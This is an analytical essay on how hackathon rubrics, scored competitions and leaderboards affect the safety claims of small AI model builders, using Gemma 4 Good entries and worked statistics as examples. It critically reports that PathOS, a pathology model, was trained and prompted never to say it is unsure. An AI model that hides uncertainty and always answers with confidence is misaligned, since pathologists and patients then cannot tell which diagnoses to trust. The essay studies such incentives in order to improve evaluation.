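# How hackathons, competitions and leaderboards shape the safety claims of small model builders

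## Small model builders and the kinds of safety claim they make

A small model builder is a person or small team that releases an artificial intelligence model, usually by adapting one that a larger organisation has published. They usually release it on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can upload and download models. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) reports that the site held about 2.56 million models in 2026. Some builders attach a short statement about safety, such as that the model refuses dangerous requests or warns people about scam messages. Some also compete for a prize or a place in a public ranking, which may affect what they test and what they write.

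Small model builders reach many people through their releases. Independent developers accounted for 39% of all Hugging Face downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022, according to the platform's own spring review (Hugging Face, 2026). But about half of the models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads in total, while the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of all downloads. A typical small release therefore has few users who could notice a false claim, though a false claim about one of the rare popular releases could mislead many people.

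### From base model to model card

A builder starts a release by choosing a base model, an already released model to adapt. Alibaba's Qwen family is the most common choice. Constellation Research, an analyst firm, quotes Hugging Face figures of 151,448 models derived from Qwen and 82,506 from Google's models, with roughly 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appearing each day in the first seven months of 2026.

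The builder then trains the base model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as a few thousand text messages with the scams labelled, to produce a fine-tune. This training can change all of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, but a method called LoRA uses less computing power by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on called an adapter. *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), a set of course notes, recommends that beginners publish only the adapter. Either kind of fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour and can weaken the base model's safety training.

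Many builders also compress the model so that it runs on a phone or a laptop. The common technique, quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits and can reduce accuracy. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* advises builders to put the compressed copy in its own repository and to document how its performance differs. Strictly speaking, a safety test on the full-size model does not test the compressed one that runs on the phone.

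The last step is to upload the model with a model card, a document that describes how the model was made, its uses, its test results and its limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2018, and Hugging Face's *Model Card Guidebook* lists developers, students, policymakers and the people a model affects among its intended readers. The card also advertises the model. The release checklist recommends a good card partly because it makes the model easier to find, and lists "Limitations and Biases" last among the six things to include. A button on the site inserts a template with placeholders, and a coding agent can fill in the card and upload the files.

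The card normally names the base model, and Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains how the site uses that entry to link the two models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these links to map the family trees of 1.86 million models. One IBM model in their data had 146 descendants, in a tree spanning five generations. A builder near the bottom of such a tree is adapting a model that was itself adapted from another, and may know little about what anyone tested in the earlier models.

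### Three settings in which builders compete

In a judged hackathon, organisers set a theme and a deadline, and judges score the entries against a rubric of criteria and points. The main example is the Gemma 4 Good Hackathon, which ran from 2 April to 18 May 2026 on Kaggle, Google's contest platform, with $200,000 in prizes for projects using Google's Gemma 4 models. *Kaggle Gemma 4 Good Hackathon* (2026), an entrant's copy of the contest pages, gives the rules. Each team of up to five people could submit one entry, with a write-up of at most 1,500 words, a video of at most three minutes and public code. Kaggle supplied no data, so the entries had no common test and each team decided what to measure. *How developers build AI for good with Gemma 4* (Cameron and Quan, 2026), Google's announcement of the winners, reports more than 1,600 entries.

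Other hackathons are much shorter. *Build with Gemma*, the page for an event in Hyderabad, advertised a single day of building followed by expert judging. More hackathons are likely, because Kaggle now lets any organisation host one free of charge, with a prize pool of up to $10,000. *Now anyone can host a global AI challenge* (Lee and Howard, 2026) introduced the service as a way for builders to develop their professional portfolios, so they stand to gain more than prize money.

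A scored competition ranks entries by a calculated score instead of by judges' decisions. The organiser gives entrants training examples and withholds the answers to a test set. Any builder can make a held-out set by keeping some examples out of training, but with a hidden test set the organiser also keeps the answers from the builder. On Kaggle, entrants typically submit predictions for every test example without knowing which count towards the public ranking during the contest and which decide the final result. This gives the winner an independent measurement, but only of what the organiser chose to score.

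A standing leaderboard is a public ranking of models with no closing date, based on scores on fixed tests or on users' votes. Builders can enter at any time and return with a better version. On Hugging Face, a builder adds a small file with a test score to the model's repository, and the score then appears on the model's page and on the leaderboard for that test. Other users can also submit scores, which the site marks with a "community" badge. Hugging Face also lists trending models, ranked by visits and likes, not test scores.

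### What counts as a safety claim

A safety claim is any statement, explicit or implied, that a model will not cause a given harm or will prevent one. Harmlessness claims and protection claims need separate evidence. A harmlessness claim is about the model's own behaviour. For example, the builder of a chemistry tutor might write on its model card, "This model will not explain how to make explosives." A protection claim is about the model guarding people against something else, as in "This model warns you when a text message is a scam."

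A builder has to test the tutor by asking it for dangerous things in many wordings and counting the refusals. Testing the scam filter requires real scams and harmless messages that resemble them. Success at one task is not evidence of success at the other, because a filter that catches every scam might still write a convincing one on request. TrueVoice, which won the safety prize at Gemma 4 Good, is a real example of a protection claim. It is meant to detect phone fraud that uses cloned voices, and a good detection rate would not show how the underlying model answers harmful questions.

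Safety claims also differ in form. The weakest form is saying nothing about safety, which still amounts to a claim when the model's purpose implies one. If a builder offers a homework chatbot for ten-year-olds without mentioning safety, parents may well assume that someone has checked that it is safe. Hugging Face's course material describes model cards as "not a requirement", and Laufer and colleagues found one for only 67% of models.

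A general disclaimer is a warning that would fit any model, such as "outputs may be biased or inaccurate". For *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers who publish generative models and examined model cards by nine of them. One card's limitations section was a single sentence that began "As with all large language models". Such a sentence is true, but readers cannot learn from it how often the model fails or at which tasks.

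With an inherited claim, the builder assumes that a safety property tested on the base model still holds for the fine-tune. The model card might contain only "Built on a model that its maker tested for safety." *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) reports that developers often trust the reputation of the company that supplied their model. That trust is a reasonable starting point, since a large supplier can usually afford more testing than a team of three, but it becomes a problem when the team's own changes have undone the safety properties the supplier tested. One developer told Tang and colleagues that reporting bias was unnecessary because the training data was already public, and guessed that other people were evaluating it.

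A measured result attaches a number to the claim, such as "catches 80% of scam messages". A comparison sets that number beside another model's. Cameron and Quan report that Gem-Care, a hackathon winner that transcribes the speech of people with speech disabilities, had a word error rate of 19.0%, against 32.7% for the base model. This is a claim about accuracy, but a safety comparison has the same structure. Comparisons are easy to skew. A developer interviewed by Tang and colleagues described competitors who published their score under the lenient version of an instruction-following test and left out the strict one.

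Any of these forms can be an overclaim, a claim stronger than its evidence supports, whether by error, by omission or on purpose. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives the general rule that a broader conclusion from a test score needs more extensive evidence. For example, a test may fully support "caught 40 of the 50 scam texts we tried" but fall far short of supporting "keeps older people safe from fraud".

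### What a measured claim has to state

To interpret a measured claim, a reader needs to know the cases, the metric, the baseline and the conditions. Published guidance mostly agrees on these, though the names vary. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposed reporting format, calls for each score, including safety results, to appear with its test, its metric and the way the tester prompted the model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member group of government evaluators. It mainly covers tests of what models can do and excludes tests of refusals, but its reasoning also applies to safety claims.

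The cases are the examples in the test. Describing them means stating which scams they cover, their language and source, and which kinds of scam the builder left out. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring, because the definition limits what they can later claim.

The metric is the quantity that the builder calculates from the results. Suppose that the invented scam filter gets 200 messages, 50 of them scams, with these results:

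| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam messages | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless messages | 15 | 135 | 150 |

Recall is the share of real cases caught, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 40 of 55, or about 73%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases flagged, here 15 of 150, or 10%. A builder who reports only one of these can hide a serious fault, since a filter that flagged every message would have 100% recall. The most important measure depends on the use. A missed scam can cost somebody their savings, but people who get a false alarm every day will probably start to ignore them.

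Precision also depends on how common scams are. A quarter of the test messages were scams. If only one in a hundred messages in someone's inbox were a scam, 10,000 messages would include 100 scams and 9,900 harmless messages. The filter would catch 80 of the scams and flag 990 of the harmless messages, so the same filter's precision would drop to about 7%.

The baseline is the score the result should beat. If the base model caught 42 of the 50 scams before fine-tuning, catching 40 afterwards is not an improvement. The conditions are everything about the set-up that could change the result: the exact version of the model, including whether it was compressed, the instructions it received, the threshold for an alarm, and who or what graded the answers. A fair comparison requires at least that both models be graded the same way.

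A result from a small test also needs a confidence interval, the range of true rates compatible with that result given the size of the test. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry ministry, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 correct answers may not be better. The scam filter's recall was measured on only 50 scams, and by the same kind of calculation its interval runs from about 67% to 89%. The 150 harmless messages don't narrow this interval because recall is calculated only from the scams.

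### The argument and its rival

The case that contests damage safety claims has four premises:

1. Contests reward things other than safety evidence, such as an impressive demo or a high score on a test of ability.
2. Builders respond to those rewards, both in how they spend their time and in how they describe their models.
3. Safety evidence is the loser. Builders skip tests and make thinner claims, or they claim more than their tests support.
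4. Nothing corrects the claims later.

The argument depends on all four premises. If a contest's judges gave points for safety tests, the first premise would be false for that contest, and if users or platforms reliably caught overclaims, the damage would be temporary. The first premise is the easiest to check, because organisers publish their rules. The third is much harder to check, because it requires some idea of what the same team would have tested and written without a contest.

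The rival explanation, which has decent evidence behind it, is that small teams lack the time and skill to test safety whether or not they compete. An academic developer told Tang and colleagues that people who build models often lack training in safety evaluation and "don't really know where to start". Another had a detailed risk section, but the company's ethics team had helped write it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical studies, likewise found that lack of time led practitioners to test for bias only superficially, and that startups had more trouble than large companies getting organisational support for such work. Those studies concern company staff, so they apply to student teams only by analogy.

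The interviews also point to causes other than lack of skill. One developer thought that his company could probably measure false or biased output, but it had put marketable efficiency figures first. Another asked "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses". These answers suggest that builders respond to rewards, as the second premise requires. But Tang and colleagues recruited people for their experience of documenting models, not for entering contests, so the answers also suggest that ordinary marketing can supply the rewards without any prize.

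Lack of time is part of both explanations, since a student team may have few free hours in any month and a one-day hackathon takes away most of them. But the explanations predict different results. If contests are the main cause, a team's claims should be better supported when it releases a model outside a contest, and a rubric that awards points for safety testing should lead to more testing. If lack of time and skill is the main cause, the claims in the team's other releases should be just as poorly supported, and the new points would go mostly to teams that already knew how to run the tests.

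## What hackathon judges reward, and what winning entries say about safety

The Gemma 4 Good Hackathon is an easy place to check the first premise, that contests reward things other than safety evidence. It was large, several winners work in health care or fraud prevention, and Google published what its judges liked about the winning entries.

### The rubric

Kaggle shows the full rules only to users who log in, so the rubric's wording comes from the entrant's copy, *Kaggle Gemma 4 Good Hackathon*. Internshala's *The Gemma 4 Good Hackathon* (2026), a listing on an Indian internship site, gives the same dates and prizes and the same weights for the first two criteria. Judges could give an entry up to 100 points:

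| Criterion | Points | What judges looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Impact and vision | 40 | A significant real-world problem, an inspiring vision and a tangible potential for good |
| Video pitch and storytelling | 30 | An exciting, well-produced video with a powerful story |
| Technical depth and execution | 30 | Innovative use of Gemma 4, in technology that works and is well engineered |

The judging criteria include nothing about safety testing, error rates or possible harm. The technical criterion comes closest, because judges had to check that the technology was "not just faked for the demo". But a scam detector that misses half of all scams could pass that check, because it isn't faked. Under the criteria's wording, a judge who cared about safety could still have counted safety as part of good engineering.

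Under the same rules, judges would score entrants "primarily on your video demo" and use the write-up and code to verify that the product worked. Internshala lists a live demo for the same purpose. A builder with three minutes of video has to choose between showing the product helping somebody and explaining a table of errors, and only the first clearly earns points. The contest brief, quoted in a developer's blog post, suggested "an application that helps millions", which invites large claims from teams with a few weeks of work behind them.

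One prize, called Safety & Trust, was worth $10,000, or 5% of the total, and rewarded work on "transparency and reliability". Reliability could well include test results, but the copied rules contain no separate rubric for this prize. Google set aside five times as much for the best uses of particular software tools.

The page with the copied rules is a plan for an entry called Bidet AI, an app that turns spoken notes into tidy text. Nine days before the deadline, the app's builder worked out that the video and the vision were worth 70 of the 100 points and concluded that "the lever to pull is the video". The plan ends with five tasks: choose a prize track, cut the video, polish the write-up, check whether a fine-tuned model would convert to a format for phones, and make a cover image. None of these tests how often the app garbles a note. The priorities are sensible given the rules, and a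 note-taking app needs less safety testing than a medical one. The plan supports the second premise, that builders respond to rewards, but only for one entrant, who may have tested the app earlier.

### What Google praised

Cameron and Quan, two product marketing managers at Google, give each of the 14 winners a short paragraph. Most of the praise is for engineering on cheap hardware and for understanding users. Judges liked that CodeBuddy, a programming tutor for Indonesian schools, works entirely offline. They also liked the "deep user empathy" of Trido, a voice-controlled whiteboard for teachers with disabilities.

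Two projects got credit for design choices that could prevent harm. Project Rosie helps vets design personalised cancer vaccines for dogs. Its model explains and advises, but the manufacturing specifications come from fixed templates, so the model has less opportunity to invent a critical detail. Acuífero·Vigía, a flood warning system in South America, keeps a record of its reasoning that people can audit. So the judges valued safety when they could see it in the design. These features don't measure how safe either system is, though. The announcement doesn't include how many floods Acuífero·Vigía missed or how often it raised a false alarm, which people living by the river would want to know.

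Gem-Care, the speech transcriber, is the only winner with an error rate in the announcement. The rate is 19.0%, about 42% lower than the base model's. But the announcement does not name the test recordings, and error rates can vary greatly between sets of recordings. *State-of-the-Art Dysarthric Speech Recognition with MetaICL for On-the-Fly Personalization* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports word error rates of 13.9% and 5.3% for the same Google DeepMind model on two collections of speech from people with dysarthria, a condition that makes speech slurred or weak. Gem-Care's 19.0% could therefore be a strong result on hard recordings or a weak one on easy recordings. The improvement over the base model is easier to trust, if the team tested both models on the same recordings and kept those recordings out of training.

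TrueVoice won the safety prize, but the announcement includes no figures for it. According to Cameron and Quan, it looks for vocal anomalies, emotional tone and fine details of timbre, and forms "a critical safety layer that actively intercepts scams" before they do harm. This is a much stronger claim than Gem-Care's because it covers what happens to victims as well as the model's output. To show that TrueVoice can detect cloned voices, a team would have to test it on cloned and genuine voices over an ordinary phone line, including clones from tools it had not trained on, and count the clones it missed and the genuine voices it wrongly flagged. To show that it stops scams, the team would also need to study whether people who see the warning hang up. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) picked four winning submissions in its own contest on voice cloning and still concluded that "there is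 no single solution to this problem".

Those are Google's words about TrueVoice, and the team may have written something more careful. A marketing post is also a poor place to look for test results, but it does show which facts Google thought worth repeating. Google included an error rate for only one of the 14 winners.

### PathOS and the reward for never being unsure

PathOS won the prize for the best project using Ollama, a program that runs models on the user's own computer. A user gives PathOS an image of a stained tissue slide and asks a question such as "Is malignancy present?" Cameron and Quan say it brings same-day cancer detection to rural clinics without an internet connection. They report that judges praised its use of reinforcement learning "to prevent clinical hedging".

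The team trained the smallest Gemma 4 model on about 19,500 examples from histopathology, the study of diseased tissue under a microscope. They then did a short round of reinforcement learning on 150 samples using GRPO. In this method, the model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores them (here on accuracy and format), and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. The *PathOS* page on Ollama lists "anti-hedging" among six behaviours the team trained into the model, and describes it as never answering "cannot determine" or "uncertain".

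The system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each question, has the same rule in capital letters. It bans phrases such as "not sure" and "difficult to", and it requires every reply to a yes-or-no question to begin with "yes" or "no".

In diagnosis, "I can't tell" is a useful answer because the pathologist can then order a different stain, ask for more tissue or show the slide to a colleague. A wrong "no" may leave a cancer untreated, and a wrong "yes" may lead to an unnecessary operation. Some images can't support either answer because they are out of focus or show the wrong part of the sample, but the PathOS prompt requires the model to answer those in the same definite form as the clear ones.

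A metric that scores answers only as right or wrong rewards guessing over abstaining. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing. If the model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero. Even a coin toss on a yes-or-no question earns half a point on average, so a builder who wants the highest score should train the model never to abstain.

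In a hypothetical test of 100 slides, a model is right 95% of the time on the 80 clear slides and 60% of the time on the 20 unclear ones. One version of the model always answers, while another leaves the unclear slides to a pathologist.

| | Right | Wrong | Left to a pathologist | Accuracy over all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 88 | 12 | 0 | 88% |
| Abstains when unsure | 76 | 4 | 20 | 76% |

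The cautious version makes a third as many mistakes but scores 12 points lower. An organiser could fix this by deducting points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses *c* points, guessing raises the expected score only when *p*, the chance of being right, is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a deduction of four points, that threshold is 80%, so the model should answer the clear slides and abstain on the others. The cautious version would then win by 60 points to 40.

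There is a reasonable case for the team's choice, since an assistant that answers "cannot determine" to everything is useless and a fixed format is easier to read and grade. The prompt also requires a sentence of visible evidence after each yes or no, which a pathologist can check against the slide. But a model can commit to an answer and still report how confident it is. Without a confidence level, the pathologist can't tell from the answers which slides need the closest look. Another small builder plans to do the opposite of PathOS. According to the model card for *Gemma 3 1B-IT reasoning LoRA*, the builder's next model, GlucoLens, "must refuse when it is unsure".

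The PathOS page has a disclaimer that is much more specific than the boilerplate on many model cards. It describes PathOS as a research tool for educational and assistive purposes, states that it is not a certified medical device, and requires a qualified pathologist to review every output before clinical use. But just below the installation commands, the team undercuts the disclaimer by telling the reader, "You now have a local AI pathologist." Google's announcement also places PathOS in an under-resourced rural clinic, where a pathologist may well not be available to review its outputs.

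The page gives speed estimates for four kinds of hardware, from 2–3 tokens (word fragments) per second on a Raspberry Pi, a very cheap small computer, to 20–30 on a desktop with a graphics card. It gives no accuracy figure, so a laboratory that installs PathOS from this page doesn't learn how often the model is right. The team may still have measured accuracy. It rewarded accurate answers in training, so it had some way to score them, and it could have put results in its Kaggle write-up or in the Hugging Face repositories that the page links to.

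Some makers of similar models do put such results on the card. Google's model card for a histopathology model from 2023 covers 11 benchmark tasks and 17 tissue types, but it's hardly fair to hold a small team to Google's standard. *ImmunoPath v2* is a better comparison. It is an adapter that predicts immune markers from tissue slides, built for the MedGemma Impact Challenge, a Kaggle hackathon for Google's medical models. On the card, its builder reports a weak result for one important marker, a balanced accuracy of 0.56, and says that no other version did better. Balanced accuracy is the average of the recall for each possible answer, so guessing on a question with two possible answers would give 0.50. The builder also directs readers who want a different marker to a different version.

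### Teams that tested without being asked

MindBridge, another Gemma 4 winner, helps Indian community health workers screen people for depression and anxiety in Hindi. In its winners' announcement, Google praises the phone app, its on-device benchmarks and its handling of local idioms, but doesn't mention the team's safety test. *MindBridge Hindi PHQ-9/GAD-7 Merged Model* (2026), a summary by Featherless AI, which hosts the model, describes that test. The team kept 224 examples out of training, including some it wrote by hand to provoke errors on the questionnaire item about suicidal thoughts.

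On this held-out set, the fine-tune's accuracy was 25 percentage points higher, and its Brier score, which measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and actual outcomes, fell by half. The app also runs a separate set of fixed rules for suicide risk, which can trigger a warning when the model misses a signal. The summary has no separate result for the suicide item, the one a health worker would most need. Even so, the team did much more safety work than the rubric called for, and still won.

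ChartLite did more testing than that but is not among the 14 winners. It is an Android app that writes up a clinic visit and checks the prescription for dangers such as a penicillin allergy. The team compared 12 models on six clinical tests, one of which used 156 real conversations between doctors and patients, and published the result for every case. It then added a medical database that uses fixed rules to raise alerts, for instance when a drug matches an allergy on the patient's record. With the database, the share of dangers flagged rose by 26 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. For the larger of the two phone-sized Gemma models, it rose from 30% to 57%.

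ChartLite's team audited the gain and estimated that only about 40% of it was real. The rest came from the scoring program, which did not credit correct warnings that were worded unexpectedly. If that split holds for the Gemma model, the true gain is about 11 points, not 27. About a fifth of the database's alerts were false. The team says in its technical brief that AI models wrote the reference answers, and that two of those models were among the ones it tested.

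Despite the team's good testing, the same write-up overclaims a few paragraphs later. It calls ChartLite "production-ready" and, in the same sentence, says it is awaiting a clinical pilot.

Fewer than 1% of entries won anything, so nearly every team lost, whatever it had tested, and ChartLite's loss doesn't show that judges punished it for its candour. To find out whether safety evidence helps or hurts, a researcher would need to get the judges' scores for a large sample of entries and grade the evidence in each one separately.

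These entries do offer some evidence on the rival explanation, that small teams lack the time and skill to test. The public repository of CDS Agent, a diagnosis assistant from the MedGemma contest, includes a plan for 900 test runs at an estimated cost of $15 to $25. The starting version answered 36% of 50 medical exam cases correctly, and the runs were meant to find a better version before the deadline. So a fairly large test can be inexpensive, and a deadline need not rule it out. But the builder already knew how to set up such a test, and planned it to raise the accuracy score, not to look for harmful mistakes.

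Time limits are harder to dismiss. *Building Sakhi* describes how one developer spent six weeks building a tool that fills in Hindi health forms from speech, for a contest that lasted less than seven weeks.

### Rubrics that ask about harm or evidence

Other organisers do give points for thinking about harm. In Technovation, a technology and business contest for school-age girls, the *Senior Division Rubric 2026-2027 season* requires teams of teenagers to explain how ethical considerations shaped particular design decisions. They must cover at least two topics from a list that includes inaccuracy, algorithmic bias and harm to particular groups. Judges also score how the team tested its product with users and what evidence it used to decide whether the product worked. The adults competing for $200,000 did not have to answer such questions.

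But the ethics item is only one of 18, and a team answers it in at most 150 words, so a thoughtful paragraph could earn full marks without any testing. Another item gives points for convincing the viewer that the product solves the problem, which rewards confidence with or without evidence. The user-testing item is probably the more valuable of the safety-related ones, because a team can't answer it well without trying the product on somebody.

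University contests vary in the same way. Claremont Graduate University's *CGU Hackathon* rubric gives 20% of the score to socially responsible impact and another 20% to ease of use, transparency and explainability. Under the first heading, judges look for "responsible intent", which is a low bar because nearly every team means well. The University of Illinois' *Evaluation Rubric & Required Content*, for a health innovation contest, comes closer to requiring evidence. Entrants choose a technology readiness level, a standard grade for how mature an invention is, and justify it with early lab data, research or a working prototype. A team that called its app production-ready would have to support that claim, but a prototype alone may be enough, which weakens the rule.

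Organisers can also make safety the task. Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and its partners held a seven-day hackathon on safer chatbots for young people's mental health that included stress testing. According to Mila's *Building Safer AI for Youth Mental Health*, it drew 333 participants in 80 teams for $10,000 in prizes, a twentieth of the Gemma 4 budget. The turnout is good evidence that builders will turn up for more than demos. But people who sign up for a safety hackathon are presumably keener on safety than most, so we can't infer much about how ordinary entrants would respond to a few extra points for safety in a rubric.

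Google's contests, by contrast, look fairly consistent. Google Research's *Spotlight on innovation* reports that judges in a health contest across Africa scored innovation, feasibility, relevance to the setting and creative use of Google's AI tools. Safety is again missing from the list, although a judge might consider it under feasibility.

Replacing judges with a calculated score doesn't solve the problem either. Zindi, an African platform for data-science contests, ran one where models had to reproduce clinicians' written responses. Entries were scored with ROUGE, which measures how many words two texts share. A post on the contest's forum objected that this rewards familiar phrasing over sound clinical reasoning, and that an answer could use the right words and still contradict good practice. Suppose the clinician wrote "do not give penicillin". A common version of ROUGE, which counts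 single words, would give the dangerous answer "give penicillin" 67% and the safe answer "avoid penicillin" 33%. Zindi did require the top ten teams to send the host their code and a video explaining their approach, which gave a person some chance to notice such errors.

The first premise therefore holds for the Gemma 4 rubric but not for some others, because organisers choose different criteria. The rubrics can't show whether awarding points for safety leads to better tests, since entrants could just as easily respond by writing better paragraphs about safety.

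### The organisers' case, and what happens after the prize

Organisers have a good answer to much of this. Hackathons let them find out what people might build without spending much money. Most of the 1,600 entries will never have real users, so testing each one fully for safety would waste a great deal of work, and a heavy testing requirement might keep out beginners with good ideas. It makes more sense to test a project once somebody decides to take it further. Google takes this position openly for its medical contests. Its *Real-world clinical applications* labels the entries as prototypes and warns that they need more development and testing before any use that affects care.

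Contests that give safety little formal weight can also reward good habits. The winner of an earlier Gemma contest, which drew more than 600 projects, was an assistant for visually impaired people. The developer's blind brother helped make sure its features were useful, according to Google's *These developers are changing lives with Gemma 3n*. He would probably notice quite a few problems that a sighted developer would miss, although feedback from one user is not a safety test.

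The organisers' case depends on people knowing that they are looking at a prototype. Google was careful about this for its medical models. *Announcing the winners of the MedGemma Impact Challenge* uses the word "demo" for most of the projects it names, and entrants often did the same. *Clinic Inbox Assistant* opens by saying that it uses only made-up examples and is not a clinical triage tool. The Gemma 4 announcement does much less to present its projects as prototypes. Cameron and Quan hope at the end to see the projects "mature", but they describe TrueVoice in the present tense as something that already stops scams.

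It also depends on the testing happening later. Sometimes a project does go further. Dawa Health, a winner of Google's African health contest, offers cervical cancer screening in Zambia, and Google now lists it among real-world applications of its models. But Google's page covers the linked write-ups only as they stood on a given date, and Google disclaims any obligation to monitor later revisions.

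Other projects turn into portfolio pieces. After the MedGemma contest, CDS Agent's builder tidied the repository "for portfolio", in the words of the change note, archiving the contest plans but keeping the test results and a live demo. That is a good use of a hackathon project, and it leaves visitors with more evidence than most. Two examples can't establish how many prototypes stay in use, and successful ones are much easier to find than abandoned ones.

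A downloadable model can stay in use after its team abandons it. Anyone can install PathOS today with two commands, and no clinical trial or regulatory review has to come first. If its team moved on tomorrow, people could still install it and get yes-or-no answers for as long as the files stayed online.

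## What a test of a few hundred examples can show

Scam Sentinel, one of the better-documented entries in the Gemma 4 Good Hackathon, is a fine-tuned model that sorts text messages, emails and call transcripts into five levels of risk, from "safe" to "critical", and recommends actions such as alerting a relative or blocking a payment. On the model card, the builder reports a test on 300 messages, with the number at each risk level, the scores of two base models on the same messages, and a check for overlap with the training data. The hackathon's rubric had no criterion for any of this. The card has enough detail for readers to redo the arithmetic, and the results support some of its claims much better than others.

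### The counts behind the percentages

The test set had 175 safe messages and 125 dangerous ones. The reported recall of 76.8% means the model caught 96 of the 125 dangerous messages, and the false positive rate of 1.1% means it flagged 2 of the 175 safe ones. It classified 269 of the 300 messages correctly.

The model therefore missed 29 dangerous messages. The card's list of limitations mentions only that "some borderline messages may be missed". But the builder had labelled just 7 of the dangerous messages as low risk, so at least 22 of the 29 were medium risk or worse. The card doesn't show how many of the 13 critical messages the model missed.

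The usual textbook formula for a confidence interval works badly on a count like 2 out of 175. It puts the false positive rate between −0.4% and 2.7%, and no rate can be negative. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests of models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and print a few lines of code for each. If a model scores a share *p* on *n* cases, the Wilson interval runs between the two values of

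(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For Scam Sentinel it gives a recall of 69% to 83% and a false positive rate of 0.3% to 4.1%. The so-called exact method, which Bowyer and colleagues consider too cautious, puts the bottom of the second range at 0.1%.

The most eye-catching number on the card is an 88-fold reduction in false alarms, from 97.7% of safe messages for the base model to 1.1%. The counts are 171 and 2, a ratio of 85.5, and the difference comes from rounding the percentages. If the second count had been 3, the reduction would have been 57-fold, and if it had been 1, 171-fold. Even if we treat the base model's rate as exact, the Wilson interval for the 1.1% rate allows a reduction of anywhere from about 24-fold to about 300-fold. So the reduction on this kind of message is certainly large, but the test is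 too small to support a figure as precise as 88.

### A low bar

The card compares the fine-tune with two untuned Gemma 4 models. The comparison would be more useful with two added programs that don't read the messages, one that labels them all safe and one that labels them all dangerous.

| | Dangerous messages caught (of 125) | Safe messages flagged (of 175) | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
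| Always "safe" | 0 | 0 | 58.3% | 0% |
| Always "dangerous" | 125 | 175 | 41.7% | 58.8% |
| Base model, same size | 121 | 171 | 41.7% | 58.0% |
| Larger base model | 122 | 138 | 53.0% | 63.4% |
| Scam Sentinel | 96 | 2 | 89.7% | 86.1% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one figure, which is twice their product divided by their sum. The builder's headline result is a gain of 28.1 F1 points over the base model of the same size. But that base model scored slightly lower than a program that flags every example, and both base models were less accurate than a program that calls everything safe. Scam Sentinel comfortably beats both base models and both of these simple programs, so the fine-tuning clearly helped.

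The base model may be better at detecting scams than its results suggest. The builder concludes that it has "no domain prior" for telling scams from normal text. But Bastion, another entry in the same hackathon, is a phone call screener built on the same Gemma model, and according to its model card, the untuned model is good at spotting scams but too conservative in labelling them. It gave its strongest label to only 9 of 50 scam calls and to none of the harmless ones.

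Phone conversations differ from text messages, so both builders could be right, but I suspect the prompts and the scoring explain much of the difference. Scam Sentinel's builder counted low-risk messages as dangerous, so a base model that answered "low" to an ordinary text was presumably marked as raising a false alarm. Rerunning the base models with a different prompt, or counting only "medium" and above as an alarm, would show how much of the gain needed fine-tuning.

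### From the test set to an inbox

About 42% of the test messages were dangerous, far more than in most people's inboxes. If only 1 message in 100 were a scam, as in the earlier invented example, then at the measured rates Scam Sentinel would catch about 77 of the 100 scams in 10,000 messages and flag about 113 harmless ones. Its precision would fall from 98% to about 40%. Allowing for uncertainty in the false positive rate alone, it could be anywhere from 16% to 71%. Its accuracy would be 98.6%, slightly below the 99% a program would get by labelling every message safe and catching no scams.

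A precision of 40% may be fine for a warning banner, but it is much worse for blocking payments, one of the 12 actions the model can recommend. According to the card, users can trust those actions because false alarms are very rare.

The model also has to answer in a fixed format that the app can read, and for 14 of the 300 messages it didn't. The builder included these in the card's totals but didn't explain how they were scored. Suppose they counted as "no alarm" and about 8 of them were harmless, the same proportion as in the rest of the test. An app that warned about every unreadable answer would then raise about 10 false alarms instead of the 2 reported on the card, a rate of 5.7%.

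The builder presents the modest recall as a deliberate choice. In the full system, a faster model reads every message first and passes anything suspicious to Scam Sentinel, which decides whether to act. The first model's stated recall is "99%+", but the card has no test of it. Even if that figure is right, a system that requires both models to flag a message can't catch more scams than Scam Sentinel does, which was 76.8% in the test. If the first model's flag is enough to warn the user, recall could be as high as 99%, but users would also get that model's false alarms, and the card has no figure for those.

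### Where the test messages came from

The builder also published the model on Ollama, where the *gemma4-scam* page lists the sources of the 300 test messages. The UCI SMS Spam Collection, a public set of 5,574 texts that is more than a decade old, supplied 230 of them. It also supplied 571 of the messages from which the builder generated the training data. The other 70 test messages were a mix of fraud cases published by the FTC, normal messages and hand-picked hard cases. Because only those 70 came from outside the UCI collection, at least 55 of the 125 dangerous test messages came from it.

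The builder compared hashes, short codes computed from each text, to check that no test message was also in the training set. This is good practice that many builders skip, but it only catches exact copies, and spammers send the same text in many slightly different versions. It also can't detect quirks that the training and test messages share. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, 425 of the spam messages came from a British complaints forum, and 3,375 of the harmless ones came from a research corpus at the National University of Singapore. A model could score well partly by learning to tell British advertising from Singaporean chat.

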